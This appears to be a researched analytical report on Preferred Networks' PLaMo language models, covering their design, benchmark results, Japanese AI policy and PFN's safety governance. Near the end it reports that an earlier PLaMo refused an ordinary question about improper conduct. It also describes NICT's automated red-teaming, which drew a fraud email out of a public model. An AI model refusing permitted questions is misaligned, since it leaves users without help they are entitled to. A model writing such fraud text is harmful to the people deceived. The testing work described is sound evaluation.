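PFN designed PLaMo 2 partly to process long texts more efficiently. In a standard model, the KV cache grows with every token. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the hybrid design that PFN used instead, called Samba. Some of its layers are state-space layers of a type called Mamba, which keep a fixed-size memory and update it at each token. The small network in the Chainer example did the same with *h*, but in Mamba the amount of old memory kept depends on the token. The other layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited number of recent tokens. Memory use therefore stays constant however long the text becomes.

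A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail, and PLaMo 2 had difficulty retrieving specific information from far back in a text. PFN therefore switched to full attention in later training, for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, which meant memory use was no longer constant. PLaMo 3 combines sliding-window attention with ordinary attention, so PFN seems to have abandoned Mamba.

Japanese text was still scarce, so PFN used language models to produce more. PLaMo-100B translated good English material and rewrote Japanese Wikipedia articles in other styles. For code, a model described an existing program in words and wrote a new program from the description. For mathematics, PFN relied mainly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 to write problems and worked solutions. PFN did train PLaMo's weights from scratch, but some of the training material came from a foreign model.

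PFN also saved computation by passing weights between its own models. In weight reuse, a large network starts with values from a smaller trained one instead of random numbers. In PFN's experiments, the loss then fell faster and stayed lower. PFN also made a smaller model from a larger one by pruning the 31-billion-parameter model to its most important 8 billion parameters and retraining it by distillation. In distillation, the small model learns to match the large one's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. PFN kept the probabilities of only the 128 most likely tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which saved memory without hurting the results much.

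PFN itself ran the benchmarks below. JMMLU tests general knowledge in Japanese, JHumanEval tests programming from Japanese instructions, and pfgen-bench, which PFN's own engineers wrote, measures the quality of Japanese text. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Model | JMMLU | JHumanEval | pfgen-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.747 |
| PLaMo 2 8B | 0.572 | 0.463 | 0.753 |
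| PLaMo 2.1 8B (pruned) | 0.635 | 0.372 | 0.725 |
| PLaMo 2 31B | 0.672 | 0.488 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B | 0.600 | 0.232 | 0.702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.786 | 0.628 | 0.587 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32B | 0.802 | 0.463 | 0.774 |

The pruned model beat PLaMo-100B on knowledge and code and came close on Japanese writing, with about a twelfth of the parameters. However, the 8B model that PFN trained without pruning also matched or beat PLaMo-100B, and it beat the pruned model on code and writing. Better training data probably explains more of the progress than pruning, and *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* credits the data for the knowledge scores. The 31B model behind PLaMo Translate was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to 今城, 平野 and colleagues in *PLaMo Translate*. By the same rule, its training also took less than a third of PLaMo-100B's compute.

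### PLaMo 3 and PLaMo 3.0 Prime

PFN developed the third generation with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). According to PFN, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, 31% of them Japanese, and distilled it into a 31B model using 1.5 trillion tokens. The public training data included a sample of Nvidia's pre-training data. If the 120B model used all its parameters for every token, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than twice PLaMo-100B's total. PFN has increased its scale slowly, even by Japanese standards. By comparison, NII used about 12 trillion tokens for LLM-jp-4.

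PFN officially released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, the version for general use, on 22 June 2026 with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering (Morishige, 2026, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*). Users can switch this mode off. There is little evidence on how the Prime models compare with current frontier models. According to codenote, an earlier version, PLaMo 2.2 Prime, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but on only one benchmark, JFBench.

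### Translation

Preferred Networks (PFN) developed PLaMo 3 Translate in response to complaints about PLaMo 2 Translate. The earlier model wrote very fluent Japanese, but it sometimes translated too freely and occasionally added or dropped information, according to PFN's *plamo-3-translate*. It was also designed mainly for Japanese and English. The new model handles 53 languages, and PFN did hundreds of times as much training and data generation for it.

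Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 Translate* names three of the methods. Back-translation takes good text in the target language and translates it into the source language, so that the model learns to produce natural writing. In iterative self-distillation, the model repeatedly learns from its own output. "Tournament-style" data generation presumably means comparing several candidate translations and keeping the best one. PFN then distilled the result into smaller models.

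PFN published one comparison with general models and another with specialised translators. In October 2026 it reported that the 31B version, priced at ¥14 per 100,000 characters of input, beat GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the average of four translation benchmarks (杨, 2026, *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型*). GPT-6.1 Sol was about a week old at the time, so PFN's comparison included a current model. PFN said its costs were a few hundredths of those of existing translation and language-model services. That cost advantage may not last, because AI Watch described GPT-6.1 Sol as roughly matching Astra for a fifth of the price.

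When PFN released the weights in November, it compared the model with Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's Hy-MT2. PLaMo performed best among models of similar size between Japanese and English, between Japanese and other languages, and between English and other languages, according to PLaMo翻訳's *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026). PFN also says that the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, beat existing translators more than 30 times its size, though it claims this only for translation into or out of Japanese. The size comparison makes PLaMo's result look slightly better than it is, because Hy-MT2's largest version is a 30B-A3B model, as kun432 notes in *Tencentの翻訳モデル「HY-MT2」を試す*. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

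Some of the benchmarks in the November comparison were PFN's own, and translation is hard to score fairly. Older measures count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference, so they penalise good translations that use different words. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), from the Japanese company Shisa.AI, instead has a language model compare each Japanese–English translation with a fixed set of others. It came out in January, well before PLaMo 3 Translate. A run on it, or a blind comparison by professional translators, would be more informative than another chart from PFN.

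Still, it is plausible that PLaMo is very good at translation. PFN's example is an English email that apologises "if our emails crossed". PLaMo used the set phrase that Japanese business writers use, while another company's service wrote that the exchange of emails had "overlapped". PFN chose the example, but training on a large amount of Japanese should improve this kind of detail. The smallest model also works on a phone in airplane mode, and companies can run any of the four models on their own servers, so they don't have to send confidential documents to an outside service.

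### Finance

PLaMo 3.0 Fin, released on 9 November 2026, is a less flattering case. PFN took an 8B base model from its work with NICT, trained it further on mostly Japanese financial data, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It ran the supervised fine-tuning on MN-Core 2, and the further training and DPO on Nvidia H100s. The scores below, all measured by PFN, come from FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026).

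| Model | Financial knowledge | Financial conversation (pfmt-bench-fin-ja) | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin (8B) | 55.8 | 8.35 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1 | 8.53 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 62.8 | 8.11 | 63.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.0 | 7.83 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6 | – | 76.2 |

The extra training raised the knowledge score from 48.0 to 55.8. Qwen3.5-9B, a general Chinese model of almost the same size, still scored higher in all three columns. PLaMo's clear win was on questions from the qualification exam for Japanese securities salespeople, where it beat Qwen by 14 points. These questions depend on Japanese rules and practice, which are less of a priority in training a general model.

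PFN reports that the model often keeps reasoning without settling on a tool when it has many to choose from, and that it ran out of space before answering in 5 to 10 of the 540 tool-use tests. It can also give plausible but wrong answers about things it doesn't know, so PFN recommends having it look up important facts and a person check the result. The model runs on a single GPU, and PFN offers to train versions on a bank's own data.

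### Is starting from scratch worth it?

PLaMo's results give reasonable support to specialised Japanese models, but weaker support to training them from scratch. ABEJA's version of Qwen2.5-32B is the most useful comparison. Further training on Japanese raised its pfgen-bench score from 0.587 to 0.774, which closed about four fifths of the gap to PLaMo 2 31B. It stayed far ahead of PLaMo on knowledge, but got worse at programming and ended up slightly behind. Among the smaller models, Swallow, which is based on Llama, was about level with PLaMo 2.1 8B on questions specific to Japan, such as its history, geography and idioms.

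The finance results support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-9B started ahead of PLaMo, so Qwen with the same financial training might well have done even better, but FinWave Japan's list of rivals doesn't include such a model. Privacy and offline use aren't decisive reasons to choose PLaMo either, because a company can also run Qwen on its own servers.

PFN's best evidence that its approach works comes from translation, but even there it is unclear how much the base model contributed. PFN attributes much of the improvement to refining the data and to distillation, and it could have applied both to a foreign model. It has also found that much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another. In *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo*, PFN used almost entirely English examples of human preferences to train a model that judges Japanese answers.

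The remaining advantages are ownership and know-how. PFN can set its own licence terms and continue developing PLaMo regardless of what Meta or Alibaba releases. It also has engineers who have pre-trained three generations of models, which is rare for a company of its size. These advantages help PFN, but they give customers who only want the best answers in Japanese little reason to pay for PLaMo.

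## Japan's domestic AI effort and PFN's positions on regulation and safety

PFN thinks the Japanese state has good reason to use models developed in Japan, whatever ordinary customers decide. It made this case in *AIの法制度について* (2024), the slides it presented on 10 September 2024 to a Cabinet Office study group that was considering whether Japan needed an AI law. In the same slides, the company opposed new legal duties for AI developers.

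### The case against new rules

METI and the communications ministry had published guidelines for AI businesses five months earlier. The guidelines cover safety, fairness and privacy, among other things, but they are "soft law", meaning companies that ignore them face no penalty. PFN thought they were enough for now. It wanted the government to first check how well companies were following them, and said only a failure of voluntary measures would justify a law. PFN's head of AI governance, 大野 (2025), writes in *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* that the company has a seat on the committee for the guidelines. This gives PFN some influence over them.

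PFN also argued that existing law covers the usual worries about AI. Victims of defamation or deepfakes can rely on the laws against defamation and fraudulent obstruction of business, and the code of criminal procedure deals with wrongful arrests. Industry laws and safety standards apply where physical safety is at stake, as in a chemical plant. PFN was especially worried that Japan might start with strict rules and relax them once the public had accepted AI. By then, it said, Japanese companies would have lost to foreign competitors.

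PFN also objected to rules based on a model's size. It said that in practical use, the quality of the training data matters more than size or the amount of training, and that the harm comes from how people use a model. It argued that such rules would hold back Japanese developers and that Japan would struggle to enforce them against large foreign companies.

The EU took the approach that PFN rejected. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The main argument for such rules is that laws on use mostly work after the harm has happened. That may be acceptable for defamation, where a court can award compensation, but much less so if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The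 developer is also best placed to examine a model before release, and nobody can recall open weights afterwards.

PFN was right that size is a crude measure. Its own PLaMo 2 8B roughly matched PLaMo-100B with far fewer parameters, so a size threshold can miss a small, well-trained model. This is a reason to add other tests, but not to stop giving the largest models special attention. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts.

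The claim about Japanese developers is weaker. PLaMo-100B's training compute was about an eighth of the EU's threshold, so a similar Japanese rule would not have applied to PFN but would have applied to some of its biggest foreign competitors. PFN's general models are still some way behind. By PFN's own figures, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, released in October 2026, scored below every rival in the comparison on mathematics, programming and questions that require a web search (春夏冬, 2026, *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査*). Enforcing a rule against foreign companies is a more serious problem, although Japan could require compliance from any company that sells there, as the EU does.

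Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, is close to what PFN had wanted. It created an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines and no rules based on model size. Many companies and experts advised the government, so PFN's influence is hard to judge. In slides for a talk two months after the vote, 大野 described how PFN follows the guidelines but took no position on the law.

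### The exception for domestic models

PFN did want the state to act in one area, saying Japan should consider using domestic language models in national security, politics, the economy and education. It argued that a foreign model's output may strongly reflect foreign ideas, culture and language, and so neglect Japan's position or interests without officials noticing. It also said that if a diplomatic dispute or a shortage of computing power cut Japan off from a foreign model, the government work that depended on it would be at risk.

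The worry about influence is reasonable, but training from scratch only partly removes it. PLaMo-100B was trained mostly on English text and program code, and PLaMo 2 was trained partly on a Microsoft model's output. The argument about access is stronger, at least for models that run on a foreign company's servers. It applies less to an American or Chinese open-weight model that the government has already downloaded, because the government could keep running that model even if it stopped receiving new versions.

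PFN also stands to gain from this exception. It sells one of the relatively few Japanese models trained from scratch, so it was asking for both light regulation of its products and government demand for them. The argument may still be right, but the study group had good reason to check it with people who don't sell models.

### Gennai, the government's AI service

Government policy has since moved in the direction PFN wanted. Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI service for government staff, opened to about 100,000 employees in May 2026 and should eventually reach about 180,000, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). PLaMo Translate became available in Gennai in December 2025, at first only within the Digital Agency. The agency wanted a model that could handle the vocabulary and phrasing of Japanese government documents, according to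 its *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*.

The agency also invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer other language models, and in March 2026 it selected seven, including PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The conditions appear in デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), the agency's slides on the selection. Each model had to run on the government's cloud and be secure enough for moderately confidential information. Applicants had to compare their models with leading foreign ones on benchmarks, explain what they were doing about false answers, bias and harmful content, and supply the models free until March 2027.

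Officials then watched each model answer 50 questions that its developer had not seen before. One sample question tested whether the model would invent the contents of a nonexistent 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty". Others were about which nationality is the laziest and how to obtain cannabis safely. The agency also tested the models' knowledge of Japanese history and the government's official positions, which relates to PFN's concern about foreign influence.

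However, the agency's idea of a domestic model is looser than PFN's. Applicants had to state whether they had trained their model from scratch or built on another one, but the conditions ruled out neither. A Japanese company could therefore apply with an adapted foreign model, although PFN had warned the Cabinet Office group about this.

The trial was due to run in several rounds from September to November 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The agency planned to test models from five companies. Three of the models, PLaMo 2.0 Prime, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2 and Fujitsu's Takane 32B, would run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the government's cloud. Staff at several ministries would see unlabelled answers from different models in random order and choose the one they preferred. The foreign models in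 Gennai in July 2026 were Amazon Nova Lite and several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

A blind test keeps loyalty to Japanese products from affecting the results, but it measures preference rather than accuracy. Fluent Japanese is one of PLaMo's strengths, and a busy official may well prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake. eWEEK also pointed out that the agency had not published the sample size, the mix of tasks or its method for counting errors. PFN released PLaMo 3.0 Prime in June, before the trial began, so a poor result for 2.0 would be weak evidence about PFN's current model.

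The agency plans to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026 and to start paying for the best models in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. It describes government purchases as a way to create steady demand for Japanese AI. A paid contract would be worth more to PFN than its selection for a free trial, and would be better evidence that officials find PLaMo useful.

### Noetra and the national model

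Noetra is a far larger effort. METI and NEDO selected it and the research institute AIST for FRONTia, a project to develop a Japanese model that can handle text, images, sound and physical data and eventually control robots. Noetra is in charge of development and AIST of more exploratory research (GENIAC, 2026). Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, according to a joint release by Noetra and its core members in July 2026. Press reports have put the planned public support at up to ¥1 trillion, but the release gives no figure.

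PFN has a larger role in Noetra than the release suggests. The release lists it among the organisations lending engineers, but PFN is also an investor, and Okanohara leads development of Noetra's model, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). Daisuke Tanaka, who leads PLaMo's development, is joining Noetra on secondment with other PLaMo engineers. PFN's role in the project is probably the best sign that other Japanese companies value its experience of training models from scratch.

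It could also hurt PFN. Okanohara must also run the company and prepare for its stock market listing, and some of PLaMo's most experienced people may have less time to work on it. Noetra's first goal is a reasoning model with advanced Japanese, which it wants to start building by March 2027 and later make available to others. PLaMo may therefore have to compete with a better-funded model whose development PFN's own chief executive directed.

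Noetra will start on computers run by Japanese providers. It then plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, starting construction in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) gives the cluster's capacity as 140 megawatts. If access to foreign technology is a national risk, this project moves part of that risk from models to chips. The risk is less immediate because GPUs already in Japan would keep working in a dispute, but Noetra would need Nvidia again for the next generation.

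The cluster also weakens PFN's old argument about size. Even if each Rubin GPU ran no faster than the H100s did in PLaMo-100B's training, the whole cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about eight days. A rule that would not have affected PFN in 2024 could apply to the model Okanohara is now developing.

### Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and national security

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power plants, aircraft and defence equipment, agreed in August 2026 to invest ¥10 billion in new PFN shares, more than PFN's revenue in the year to January 2021. PFN said the investment depends on approval by its shareholders. The companies intend to make machines and systems more intelligent and autonomous, mainly in social infrastructure and national security.

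The announcement doesn't mention a particular weapon, military system or customer. The work could concern anything from maintenance to autonomous vehicles, so it would be premature to say that PFN is developing weapons. Still, military use is a realistic possibility given Mitsubishi Heavy's business, and Japan's defence procurement agency already funds PFN's L2000 chip. The AI policy in Preferred Networks' *AI Governance* commits the company to respecting life and liberty but has no rule on military work. A clear position on specific questions, such as whether a person must approve any use of force, would be more useful here than a general commitment.

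### How PFN manages risk

The policy has three principles. Under "transparency", PFN promises to disclose as clearly as possible what its technology can and cannot do. Under "risk-readiness", it promises to consider every risk it can foresee, including those that are hard to measure. "Integrity" means that PFN will not ignore inconvenient discoveries about its technology.

PFN has a fairly detailed procedure for applying these broad promises. As 大野 described it, a project team asks a risk evaluation committee for a risk assessment. The committee gets advice on AI risks from a separate AI governance team, then tells the project team which precautions to take. Project teams also record which items in PFN's AI quality guidelines they will follow, and why. The chief executive chairs the risk and compliance committee that oversees this process and reports to the board. 大野 was both head of AI governance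 and an engineering manager in the division responsible for AI products. That overlap is understandable at a company with a few hundred employees, but it leaves little separation between the people who build products and those who check them.

PFN had more experience with the risks of industrial AI than with those of language models. In *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方*, 大野 (2025) presented examples of quality control for industrial machines, a statistical model of the human body and an automated petrochemical plant. He said PFN was still searching for the right methods for large language models. A risk assessment at the release of a PLaMo model had convinced the company that it needed stronger governance.

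If harm comes mainly from use, as PFN told the Cabinet Office group, then controlling use is very important. As of 2024, PFN's terms banned using PLaMo's output for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people or companies, such as important decisions about credit, education, employment, law or medicine. PFN also said it checked logs, collected feedback and investigated users who broke the rules. The ban allows drafting, translation and research in these fields, so it is compatible with PFN's wish for domestic models to be used in education and the courts. But PFN is unlikely to notice violations when customers run PLaMo on their own servers, or when anyone can download the weights.

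Matlantis has a different kind of safeguard, in which PFN voluntarily limits the chemical elements the software can simulate. The slides do not list the excluded elements or explain the choice, though the most likely reason seems to be to prevent research on dangerous materials. The limit applies to every user, regardless of intent. PFN therefore accepts in its own product that restricting what a model can do is sometimes better than relying on rules about its use, which is also the main idea behind safety rules for the most capable models.

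### The Hiroshima Process report

The most detailed public account of PFN's safety testing is its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, which it published on 11 April 2025 in response to a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. The report's answers on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm) are difficult to reconcile with each other.

| Subject of the question | PFN's answer on red teaming |
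|---|---|
| Testing before a model leaves development | PFN is "considering" it for language-model products |
| Use of independent experts | An external organisation "will" carry it out |
| Protection of intellectual property | PFN does it "as necessary" |
| Response to vulnerabilities and new risks | PFN does it for products "as necessary" before release |

One possible explanation is that PFN had already done red teaming on other products and was only planning it for PLaMo. A month earlier, 大野 had listed expanding red teaming among PFN's next steps, which suggests that PFN had already done some. Either way, PFN was selling PLaMo Prime while still considering tests for bias and for unsafe answers to Japanese questions.

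PFN also reported that it does not disclose test results "unless required by contract". It publishes technical papers, including one on PLaMo-100B's training data, and its terms and user guides describe significant limitations. But the public can't learn from these how often PLaMo gives dangerous answers. Withholding test results falls short of PFN's own transparency principle, and is harder to justify for a model that government staff use than for software built for one factory.

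The answers also leave out the most severe risks, such as models that help people make weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Asked about "unreasonable" and systemic risks, PFN referred to government guidelines and its governance team. 大野's July slides do list the misuse of expert knowledge and criminal use among the risks that PFN's guidelines cover, and the 2024 slides include the danger of an autonomous plant behaving unexpectedly and injuring people. This focus on ordinary and industrial risks is defensible for a developer well behind the most capable models, but it will be less defensible for Okanohara's work at Noetra.

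### Testing with NICT

PFN has since become more involved in safety testing. It joined a task force that the government's AI safety institute set up in October 2025 to improve its tools for evaluating AI (AISI Japan, 2026). Other members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft. NICT then helped with the safety evaluation of PLaMo 3.1 Prime, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). In PFN's example, the previous version refused to answer a question about improper conduct, while the new one explains what is wrong with the question's premise. The new response may be more helpful, but one example is not enough to show that the model is safer.

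On 14 October 2026, PFN, NICT and the cloud company SAKURA internet announced a plan to put NICT's automated evaluation system into practical use. Because developers can train a model on any fixed list of test questions, NICT's system keeps generating new ones. One prototype, WISDOM-AR, prompted a publicly available model for a deceptive email in the name of an invented authority. The model produced text suitable for investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR flagged the risk of financial harm. Another, WISDOM-CE, compares answers with a large collection of web pages, and detected that a foreign model had given the wrong plot for the folk tale Momotaro. The system should also generate training data to correct the faults it finds.

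This approach could fix a weakness in PFN's earlier testing, and the communications ministry has requested about ¥46 billion for such a system in the next budget. But PFN is an awkward partner for an independent evaluator. It plans to build PLaMo's successors into the system to make it more capable. SAKURA, which sells access to PLaMo, wants to apply the system to the Japanese and foreign models it offers. PLaMo could therefore help judge both itself and its competitors, and language models can favour answers that resemble their own. Publishing the questions and results after each round would let outsiders check for this. The partners have not yet said which models they will test, how often, or how much they will publish.
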